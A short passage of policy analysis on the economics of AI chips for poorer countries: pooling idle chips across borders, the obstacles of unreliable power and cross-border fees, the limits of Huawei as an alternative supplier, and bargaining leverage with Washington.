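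Sharing chips makes sense because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. A $30,000 chip that lasts four years and works 20 percent of the time costs about $4.28 per hour of use, before electricity and other costs. If four countries with that level of demand took turns using it, it could work 80 percent of the time and cost $1.07 per hour. They would need reliable power, which rules out much of West Africa, where *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* describes daily blackouts. They would also have to avoid taxing one another. If each country charged 30 cents per hour at its border, the three countries using the chip from abroad would pay 28 percent more than its basic cost.

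China is another possible source of chips, but Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, and Chinese companies want Huawei's chips themselves. Buying them can also be politically awkward. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei AI chips, and the government distanced itself from the plan within days.

Even a weak alternative can help a buyer negotiate. The Gulf states got American chips partly because Washington feared they would turn to China. Most poor countries can't expect the same treatment, because Washington has much less reason to worry about losing an order for 1,000 chips than one for 500,000.
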